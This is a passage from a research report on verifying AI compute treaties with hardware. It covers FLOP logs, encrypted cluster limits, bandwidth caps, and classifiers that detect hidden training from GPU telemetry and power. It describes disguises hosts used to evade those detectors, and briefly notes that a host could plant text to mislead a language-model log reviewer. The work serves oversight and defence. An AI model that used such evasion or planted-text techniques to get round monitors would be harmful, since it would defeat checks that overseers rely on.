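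A dynamic declaration avoids the problem because the guarantee processor doesn't have to predict anything. If the program ran its loop 41,000 times, the record contains 41,000 rounds, and the processor adds them up. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much Rice's theorem matters for accelerator workloads, since the theorem covers all possible programs and real training code may be much simpler. The disadvantage of a dynamic declaration is that the processor can detect a violation only once the run is under way. This hardly matters for a cap on operations, because the processor can track the total as it approaches the limit.

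### Random re-execution

So far the graph is only the developer's own account. Unless the accelerator can be trusted to execute its kernels faithfully, the guarantee processor must recompute part of each result, using the spot checks mentioned earlier (random re-execution).

Matrix multiplication shows why a small processor could do this. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but recomputing one entry of the result takes only 16,384. If the host had filled 1% of the entries with invented numbers, checking 300 random entries would find at least one invented number with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and would take fewer than 5 million operations. The processor must choose the entries after the accelerator has stored the result. Otherwise the host could calculate only the entries that would be checked.

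Re-execution can show that an accelerator performed its declared operations, but it can't rule out undeclared ones. An accelerator could do all of its declared work correctly and spend the rest of its time on a secret training run. To catch that, the guarantee processor would have to compare the declarations with the accelerator's timing, power use or operation counters. Baker and colleagues list a version of this as an open research problem: using the data that pass between accelerators to verify that a cluster executed only the workload its owner claimed. Re-execution is also harder if the result depends on something inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor cannot read.

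### Counting operations across a cluster

For a cap on total operations, the guarantee processors don't need the whole compute graph. They need to know only how much work could have contributed to a given piece of data, and the FLOP log in Petrie and Aarne's design records just that. It assumes that each accelerator has an interlock, which keeps an up-to-date count of the accelerator's own operations. The log then works as follows:

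1. The host switches every accelerator off and on again, leaving it off long enough for its memory to lose any stored data.
2. Each interlock generates a new session ID for itself and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts its entire FLOP log in front of the data as a prefix.
4. The receiving interlock reads the prefix and adds any new sources to its own log. For a source that is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

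The log lists every source separately because a single running tally would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one accelerator does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | FLOP log | Single running tally |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A's log: A 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| A sends data to B, which does 1,000 FLOP | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | B: 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 |
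| B sends its result back to A | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The correct total is 3,000, but the tally gives 5,000 because A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, which B's figure already includes. In a real training run, this error would quickly make the tally useless. If two accelerators with tallies of 2,000 kept swapping data, both tallies would double with each swap. After 76 swaps they would exceed 10^26, even if neither accelerator had done any more work.

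Keeping the maximum also deals with outdated counts. If A does another 500 FLOP and sends data to B again, B replaces the 2,000 in its log with 2,500. If an older message from A arrives late, B keeps 2,500. To apply the treaty rule to a file of weights, the guarantee processor adds up the counts in the file's log and checks that the sum is no more than 10^26.

Each accelerator's entry in the log takes 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so entries for a million sources take roughly 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider that insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. The log's size would matter more on a cluster that exchanged many small messages, but intermediate machines could combine the counts of whole groups.

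A full compute graph is far larger than a FLOP log. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator may run 10 kernels a second and that describing each kernel takes about 1 kilobyte. For 100,000 accelerators, the graph would grow by 1 gigabyte a second, or about 2.6 million gigabytes over a 30-day run. The FLOP log for the same accelerators would take about 3 MB and would grow during the run only as new sources appeared. A million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes of graph data a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. Most other rules would need the graph, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves and summarise the results periodically, perhaps each time the developer saved the weights.

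The timing of the prefix creates a loophole. It is sent before the data, so an accelerator could keep computing while it sends a long stream, and this later work could affect the end of the stream without being counted in the prefix. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance for this work to the count in the prefix and stopping the stream if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. The interlock would hold back incoming data until the stream had finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because receivers keep the maximum count instead of adding counts together.

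### A different definition of training compute

The FLOP log counts every operation that could have influenced the data. This rule differs from the legal definition in several places. The table compares the European Commission's rules with what would follow from Petrie and Aarne's design.

| Work | Does the Commission count it? | Would it enter the FLOP log? |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data that the developer discards | Yes | Only if the accelerator that made the data later sends something that reaches the model |
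| Training a reward model | No | Yes, because its scores influence the model |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Yes, if the parent's log accompanies its outputs |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes, if the interlock counts all operations |
| Evaluating the model | No | Yes, if the same accelerators then continue the training without a restart |

In most of these cases the log's total is higher than the Commission's. An honest host could therefore fail a cap that it had met under the legal definition, though a verifier might welcome the higher count. Discarded synthetic data can instead make the log's total lower than the Commission's. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may miss work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at generating examples of reasoning.

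A treaty could avoid the mismatch by using the log's definition and setting the cap somewhat higher to allow for the extra operations the log counts. Otherwise the guarantee processors would need a compute graph detailed enough to identify the excluded operations and subtract them, and the log would lose much of its simplicity.

### Easy rules and hard rules

Rules about quantities are the easiest to encode. Petrie and Aarne expect that counting the linked accelerators or the operations behind an output will be fairly straightforward if the compute graph is accurate, and they allow 4 person-years for such basic checks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a treaty can also set its threshold in operations per second, which limits the size of a cluster instead of the size of a run. Ansari writes that Executive Order 14110 similarly required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded 10^20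 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Rules about the type of training are harder to check, because the checker has to recognise a pattern in the computation. Petrie and Aarne's examples include whether a workload uses gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, and whether it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs. Ordinary inference leaves the weights unchanged, so a compute graph that shows them being updated would be strong evidence of training. But a developer can arrange the same mathematics in many ways, and a host trying to hide a violation would choose an unusual one. Petrie and Aarne allow at least 10 person-years just to explore these more sophisticated checks.

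A rule against dangerous capabilities would have to be checked with a test. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring tests of how much new frontier models would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. A guarantee processor might confirm that the agreed test ran on the right model and that the score stayed below a limit, but it could not confirm that the test measured the danger well. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use a cap on training compute as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough.

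A model's purpose may be the hardest thing to encode. The European Commission gives examples of models that all took 10^24 FLOP to train. It would probably treat one trained on a broad range of text as general-purpose, but not one that can only transcribe speech or play chess. The difference lies in what the models can do, which the Commission expects to judge case by case. A machine could apply a substitute, such as a list of approved training datasets, but the rule would then be about datasets instead of purpose.

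The easy rules go out of date. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could produce what takes 10^26 today, and it would pass easily. The EU already has this problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

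Changing a number in a treaty policy would be technically simple if the programmers kept it in a separate settings file. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes within an agreed range could need fewer approvals than a rewrite of the whole check. The parties would still have to agree on the new number.

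## Can a single accelerator tell what workload it is running?

A count of operations doesn't show what the operations were for. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's computing goes to inference and 20% to training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. A declared compute graph might expose the lie, but it would be simpler if the hardware could recognise training without a declaration.

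Training and inference are hard to tell apart from inside one chip. An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices whether it is part of a large training run or answering chatbot requests. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload analyses in which over 90% of floating-point operations in large language models involve matrix multiplication.

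One simple way to distinguish training from other workloads is to compare how much arithmetic a workload does with how much data it moves to and from memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this on an H100, and 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range typical of training. Part of the overlap comes from prefill, the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, because the model processes many tokens at once, much as it does in training. Decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, is easier to tell apart from training because it is limited by memory speed.

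### Signals that still differ

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data, as in inference. The backward pass calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update does the most to distinguish training from inference, which has no such phase. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the accelerator briefly draws less current. Training also has to store the proposed changes (gradients) alongside the weights, so memory fills up in a different pattern when a job starts.

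Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use is the hardest signal for a host to avoid, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens the accelerator processed can't use that ratio directly, because inference on three times as many tokens would take about the same energy as training. How power varies over time is more informative than total energy.

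In a training run that spans many accelerators, the chips work on different data and then exchange gradients so that they all end up with the same weights. Chips that run inference together also exchange data, but not gradients. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that gradient traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, so an intelligence agency that monitors the data centre's outside connections would miss it.

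The exchange also makes a training cluster's power rise and fall about once a second, because the accelerators all calculate and then all wait for data. An inference server adds and drops requests at every step, so its power has no steady cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, from whole-facility power readings taken only twice a second. The power traces were simulated, though, and a real facility may contain other equipment with a similar cycle.

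### Nine built-in measurements

Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset had identified undisguised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate disguise, but two studies published later that year ran such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine measurements that Nvidia's management software reports once a second on any recent Nvidia GPU, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading them doesn't slow the workload or reveal the model or its data. The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs covered 93 kinds of training (59 of them disguised), 40 kinds of inference, and 19 kinds of other work (16 in one of the paper's tables), such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency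 mining.

The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. It labelled 30-second stretches of telemetry as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. A verifier might therefore not need a new classifier for each new chip, at least among Nvidia's.

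The researchers then ran five rounds in which they designed new disguises and retrained the classifier. The table shows how often the classifier detected each group of disguises before it had trained on any disguised examples, and after it had trained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

| Round and type of disguise | Trained on undisguised work only | Trained on other disguises too |
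|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how heavily the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3. Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Spreading a disguise over several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5. Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not measured | 43–87% |

The classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar disguises averaged 95.2% across those designed without access to its internals, and 92.2% with the fifth round included. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

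The tests covered single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. All the disguises were changes to ordinary PyTorch code. A host that wrote its own low-level programs for the accelerator might disguise its workload better.

Rahman and Tajdari's results also depend on their assumption that the host can't forge the counters. They list what would make it true: a protected way to read the counters, signed transmission of the readings, and a secure startup process for the monitoring software. Nobody has built the governor yet, so the results only indicate how well a classifier might work inside it.

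### The current drawn by one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe instead of the counters. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. If the verifier owned the probe, the host could change the readings only by changing what the accelerator did.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 covered 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was 97% accurate on models it had not trained on. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%.

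They also report a macro F1 of 0.955, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its examples that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages the scores for the three classes equally, so a good result on the largest class doesn't outweigh a poor one on a smaller class.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the other, which hides small weight updates in a long stream of inference, between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest score, 43%, came from a similar disguise.

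An extra rule that checks for the dip in current during a weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would detect a disguise they had not thought of. They also set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their own recordings of permitted work. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added some false alarms.

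The study used only one H200, so it can't show whether the classifier would work on another unit. Its inference recordings contained prefill but no decode. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested both published classifiers on new recordings from the same GPU model and type of probe. The one trained with disguised examples caught all the training Kimpson had hidden beside inference, but it also flagged every recording of permitted prefill. The one trained without them flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed the best-hidden training run. Kimpson used a lower sampling rate and a much smaller model, which may explain some of the disagreement. A verifier would face similar differences between the laboratory and the host's data centre.

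### Why a hostile state is a different test

A classifier's accuracy in testing is a fair guide to its accuracy on later workloads only if they resemble the ones tested. A state that can practice against the classifier will make sure that they don't. It needs only one disguise that works, so the classifier's worst result matters more than its average over 20 families of disguise. The worst result so far comes from research that used 117 GPU-hours in total, and a state could use millions.

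In their fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari had access to the classifier from round four and found disguises that evaded it up to 94% of the time. Retraining the classifier fixed this, but only because they could label examples of their own disguises. A verifier would have no such examples until somebody discovered what the host was doing.

Rahman and Tajdari think defenders have the advantage because disguising a workload wastes too much computing power to be economic at the frontier. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% on four of their models. If the same slowdown applied to a large cluster, the 29-day run on ten thousand H100s would take 40 to 94 days. That delay might well deter a company that competes on cost, but a government that expected a military advantage might accept it.

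A long training run also gives the verifier many chances to detect it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. Training may be harder to hide on a large cluster, because the host must also disguise the traffic between chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training on several GPUs, even with disguises that the classifier had not trained on. Nobody has tested this on the thousands of chips that a frontier run needs.

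### Why most alarms would be false

Even when no one disguises their workloads, 97% accuracy is less impressive if violations are rare. If a verifier screens 10,000 workloads, 1% of them are prohibited, and the classifier is right 97% of the time on both kinds, it will correctly flag about 97 prohibited workloads and wrongly flag about 297 permitted ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
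| Prohibited | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Permitted | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 394 | 9,606 | 10,000 |

Only 97 of the 394 alarms are true, or about 25%. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

share = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of workloads that are prohibited, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here p is 0.01, d is 0.97 and f is 0.03. If only one workload in a thousand were prohibited, there would be about 31 false alarms for every true one.

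Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs in their collection were training. With their measured detection and false-alarm rates, about 25% of alarms would again be correct if only 1% of workloads were prohibited. If disguise cut detection to 43%, the verifier would miss 57 of the 100 prohibited workloads, and only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

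The verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more violations. At a 97% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be true. The required rate also depends on how often states cheat, which the verifier doesn't know.

### What an alarm can support

In the example, an alarm raises the probability of a prohibited workload from 1% to 25%, which could justify the verifier asking the host for an explanation or opening stored logs. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish that a state broke its agreement.

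An alarm can't support a finding of breach, even if the classifier identifies the workload correctly. Most proposed treaties would allow some training, up to a cap on total operations. A run near the cap needs thousands of accelerators, so detecting training on one of them reveals almost nothing about the total. An alarm would mean more under a rule that reserved certain accelerators for inference, because any training on those would break the rule. Even then, the flagged work might be harmless. In one of Kimpson's tests, the GPU ran the training computations but discarded every update, so it produced no new model, and Kimpson's detector flagged all of it.

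The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of compliance when the host has had time to practise evading the classifier. A classifier is therefore a poor basis for the verdict, but a guarantee processor could still use one to choose which workloads to examine more closely.

### Comparing the signal with declared work

One proposed remedy is for the host to declare which workloads an accelerator will run and for the verifier to record the accelerator's electrical current during each one. The detector then raises an alarm whenever the signal departs from those recordings. The verifier doesn't have to anticipate disguises, and the host has to make hidden training look like a particular declared workload, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

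Kimpson tested a workload detector on an H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from idle time, prefill and decode, but it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing hidden training, under five types of disguise. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

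The detector's weak point is the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm for nearly all the time the GPU was idle. A verifier would notice that, but would find it much harder to notice a host that secretly trained during the recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings hid the hardest run completely, without causing extra false alarms that could have alerted the verifier. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and later test the detector with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

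All of this used one small model with 168 million weights. A real data centre might serve dozens of models under changing loads, and each workload would need its own recordings. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the type that had worked best in the two earlier studies.

### More signals, old logs and a language model

Using several signals would make any of these detectors harder to fool. Rahman and Tajdari found an example by accident when they compared a desktop GPU's reported power with the reading from a smart plug at the wall. Some of their disguises made the CPU work so hard that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific work, and none of this increase appeared in the GPU's measurements.

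Monfared and colleagues propose a signal that needs no trusted hardware. The verifier sends the accelerator a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the response. An accelerator that is secretly running another workload should respond late. They present this as a rough indicator of use, not a proof.

Extra signals help most when they fail for different reasons. If two detectors each independently missed a disguised workload half the time, both would miss it a quarter of the time. But a host that trains more slowly weakens the power, network and timing signals together. Relying on a single signal is riskier still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone place only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a machine could have done.

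Petrie and Aarne suggest rerunning improved classifiers on old logs as a deterrent, and the 2026 results make this look more promising. Once Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had examples of a disguise, it found that disguise every time. A verifier who learned of a trick in 2029 might therefore be able to find its use in 2027, though the host would still have the model it had trained. The logs would need enough detail for the new classifier to work. Nine readings a second take only a few megabytes a day for each accelerator. Gargiulo and Kulp's full recordings would take about 1.7 terabytes a day at two bytes a reading, but their classifier was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 of the readings, which would take less than 7 gigabytes a day.

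Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model could review the logs inside the host's data centre, checking the programs sent to the accelerator and the usage statistics for signs of camouflage that a simpler classifier would miss. The model could run on the monitored accelerators or on separate secure hardware. Because it would run locally, the host could be confident that the logs stayed in the data centre.

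Neither 2026 study tested this idea. A language model might be better at judging whether a program makes sense for its declared purpose, but the host would write the programs the model reads and could include text meant to mislead it. The host could also practice against a copy of the model, as it could with any other classifier. Petrie and Aarne call for collections of permitted and prohibited workloads, and for people to try to defeat the checks. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have published their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have released the code for their workloads, so other researchers can now start this work.

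## Can chips enforce a limit on the size of a cluster?

The signals from one accelerator are weak evidence of what it is working on, but its connections are easier to check. An interlock could record which other accelerators the chip exchanges data with. A treaty could therefore limit the size of a cluster without anyone having to decide whether the work was training or inference. The guarantee processors would only have to establish that a group of accelerators was no larger than the permitted size and exchanged no data with accelerators outside it.

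A small group of chips also needs a long time to reach a high total. At the rate assumed earlier, 128 H100s would take more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and by then their model would probably be out of date. But the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days, so a treaty with a low cap would need smaller groups.

Proposals for limiting cluster size rely on encryption, slow connections, or both. Encryption can keep accelerators outside a group from using the group's data. Slow connections limit how much data a group of accelerators can exchange with the outside.

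### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol in which guarantee processors give decryption keys only to approved partners. It combines two kinds of encryption. With public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message that only the holder of the matching private key can open, but the method is slow. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock data, and it is fast enough for the traffic between accelerators. The protocol uses public-key encryption to distribute the symmetric keys:

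1. The host declares a network graph, which lists the devices by ID and shows which of them may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a table stored locally or from an external governance system that must first approve the connections.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
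5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its private key and can also check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The host could still run a cable to an accelerator outside the group, but that accelerator couldn't decrypt the data it received. All of this assumes that each public key belongs to a genuine device, which attestation has to establish.

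With external approval, the host would have to report every cluster before starting work. The governance system could then count the members and limit time or bandwidth without receiving any information about the workload. External approval would also avoid some public-key encryption in very large clusters. A stored table would keep the host's cluster configurations private, but the guarantee processors would have to check the declared graph against the cap themselves.

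The manufacturer would normally supply the table, as Nvidia already does for checking devices that have no internet connection. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring flexHEG manufacturing publish its own table, so that third parties can compare the tables.

The treaty policy would have to limit the total number of accelerators that data can reach through any chain of connections, not just the number of partners each accelerator has. In one common way of combining results, accelerators form a ring and each passes data only to the next, so a rule that allowed two partners per accelerator would permit a ring of a hundred thousand. Some network switches also perform calculations on the data that pass through them, and Petrie and Aarne would require those switches to be flexHEG devices too.

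### What one compromised device would expose

Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so the protocol gives each sender a single session key for all its recipients. This saves work, but each recipient then holds the session keys of all the devices that send to it. An attacker who compromised one recipient could read whatever those devices sent to anyone and forge messages from them.

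Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of their earlier traffic. An attacker who had only the session keys could not produce these signatures, so recipients would discover forged messages. The attacker could still read the traffic, which may be the bigger problem for a limit on cluster size. A host that had compromised one device could use it to pass the group's data to accelerators outside the group. In many training runs, every member receives the combined result of each step, so compromising one device in each of two groups might be enough to join the groups.

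### How much encryption a size limit needs

On the estimates given earlier, encryption would take about 3% of an H100's capacity for NVLink traffic, 11% for memory and 0.5% for PCIe. (The PCIe formula that Petrie and Aarne print uses the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result they state is right for PCIe.)

A size limit doesn't require encrypting memory traffic, which would add the most overhead. An accelerator's memory would sit inside the secure enclosure, and only traffic that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. If each accelerator had its own enclosure, both NVLink and PCIe traffic would need encryption, for a total overhead of about 3.5%. If a whole server or rack shared an enclosure, the NVLink traffic could stay inside it and the overhead would fall to about 0.5%. However, an attacker who opened the larger enclosure would gain access to many accelerators at once.

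### Fixed sets and bandwidth caps

Even a closed group has to receive training data or users' prompts from outside and send back answers. A host could use the same connection to exchange training results with another group.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a way to limit cluster size in 2024. In their "fixed set", an accelerator can exchange data at high speed only with a pre-authorised group, or pod. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the manufacturer builds in the pod's membership. Encrypted cluster formation could have a similar effect, because a guarantee processor can restrict which accelerators can decrypt its data.

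Scher and Thiergart adapt the idea to accelerators already in use. In their example, each pod has 128 H100s. Connections inside a pod can exceed 400 gigabits a second, but those between the pod and everything else are limited to 1 megabit a second in each direction. Special networking equipment would have a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor the switch's position without seeing the host's algorithms, weights or data. Inspectors would also have to check the supply of cables and guard against hidden transmitters, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

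In this version, the evidence comes from inspectors, not the accelerators. But an interlock could enforce the same limit, and the guarantee processor could include it in a verdict. Scher and Thiergart rate their version as highly feasible and expect development to take less than two years. Its weakness is that a state leaving the treaty could quickly restore the fast connections. A fixed set would be harder to undo, but Rahman points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that no current hardware has one, and that chips already sold could gain one only if they had suitable firmware.

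### Why inference can tolerate slow links

In data-parallel training, each pod holds a copy of the model, and the pods exchange and average their gradients after every step. Each weight has one gradient, so the exchange involves about as much data as the model itself.

Scher and Thiergart base their example on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. If each gradient takes 2 bytes, a pod has to send about 810 gigabytes and receive as much again. The time for one exchange is

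time = number of weights × 2 bytes ÷ bandwidth.

A 400 Gb/s connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, so it would take about 16 seconds to send the data for one training step. Meta's pods completed a step every 6.2 seconds, so they needed about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, which they could get by using several of these connections at once. A 1 Mb/s connection carries 125 kilobytes a second, so it would take 75 days to send the data for one step and 20 years for a hundred steps.

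Inference needs far less bandwidth than training, because only text has to enter and leave the pod. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits for each token, which is enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary of 128,000. From Meta's published figures, they estimate that a pod of 128 H100s could read about 40,000 prompt tokens a second, which takes 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, and a cap can be set anywhere between the two.

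A host could also divide the model itself among pods, with a few layers on each. The pods would then exchange the intermediate results for every token instead of gradients. This needs much less bandwidth than exchanging gradients for the whole model, but it still exceeds the cap. In an example designed to need little communication, Scher and Thiergart calculate that 1 Mb/s would carry the results for only 12.5 tokens a second. If compression raised that 100-fold, to 1,250 tokens a second, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama.

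### Training that rarely communicates

These calculations look much less reassuring if pods don't have to exchange gradients after every step. Ansari considers distributed training one of the main threats to governance based on computing power. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which appeared in 2023. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The pods then share only the overall change in their weights, average the changes and continue from the result.

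Scher and Thiergart took this into account when they chose their cap. They assumed that pods might exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold. A pod training Llama would then send 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes a second. That is about 150 times what inference needs, compared with 1.5 million times without these reductions.

Their cap would still slow this kind of training about 100-fold. Sending 8.1 gigabytes at 1 Mb/s takes 18 hours, while the pod needs only about ten minutes to compute the next 100 steps. To avoid sitting idle, it would have to train for more than 10,000 steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps. Training with that interval worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million weights, but somewhat worse for one with 1.1 billion.

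According to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers trained it over the internet, and the hardware spent 94.5% of the time computing. They compressed the data sent between machines 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The compression that Scher and Thiergart took from fine-tuning experiments has therefore now worked in the main training of a large model.

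Covenant-72B is still small by current standards. Training it took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (July 2025) called it unclear how far low-communication training methods could keep up with frontier models.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what would happen at larger scales. It treats the efficiency of a distributed run, relative to a run in one data centre, as a product of separate losses:

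efficiency = s × c × r × a

Here s is the effect of exchanging data less often, c that of compression, r that of averaging many copies, and a that of dividing the model among pods (a is 1 if each pod holds a whole copy). The first of these falls slowly:

s = 1 − α × log10(H)

where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α depends on the size of the model. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so exchanging data every 50 steps costs only about 9%. Compression costs about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging. Copies that train on different data drift apart, and their average can be worse than any of them. In Rahman's scenarios r ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, and it gets worse as the number of copies grows.

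In the simulator, a 10^25 FLOP run is 37% efficient if the groups have connections of 100 Mb/s, which is within the range of home broadband. The hardware would cost about three times as much as for a run in one data centre, and slower connections raise the cost steeply.

| Bandwidth of each group | Modelled hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Mb/s | $13 million |
| 300 Mb/s | $19 million |
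| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

The lowest speed in this comparison is ten times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest, which is some evidence that the cap would still work against 2026 methods. But Rahman's groups have the computing power of at most 16 H100s, while Scher and Thiergart's pods have that of 128. Larger pods need fewer copies of the model and so lose less to averaging. A cap of 1 Mb/s on large pods might therefore be weaker than it appears from the table.

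The figures themselves are also uncertain. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, but the scenarios go up to 250 times as many copies. Most assumptions about larger scales are pessimistic, but Rahman also assumes the developer has unlimited training data and is willing to train for up to two years.

Rahman recommends against bandwidth caps, but the objection is to caps on the ordinary internet connections of undeclared sites. A developer with expensive hardware could easily buy a faster connection, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. Scher and Thiergart's cap would apply to declared pods that inspectors monitor. It could work there and still do nothing about hidden accelerators.

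A change in how developers use computation could also weaken the cap. Scher and Thiergart consider a future in which most of the computation for a new model goes into generating synthetic data. The pods would generate that data by running inference at full speed, and only a small part of the work would need fast connections.

### Lower caps, less memory and FLOP logs

The parties could respond to better training methods by lowering the cap. It has to leave enough bandwidth for inference, but Scher and Thiergart think compression could reduce a token from 17 bits to less than one. At one bit per token, a pod's prompts would need only 5 kilobytes a second, and the cap could fall more than tenfold. The parties could also set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. A pod writes text more slowly than it reads it, so its answers need only about 17 kilobytes a second, even without compression.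 Pods in a training run have to send gradients as well as receive them, so a strict limit on outgoing data would slow the whole exchange.

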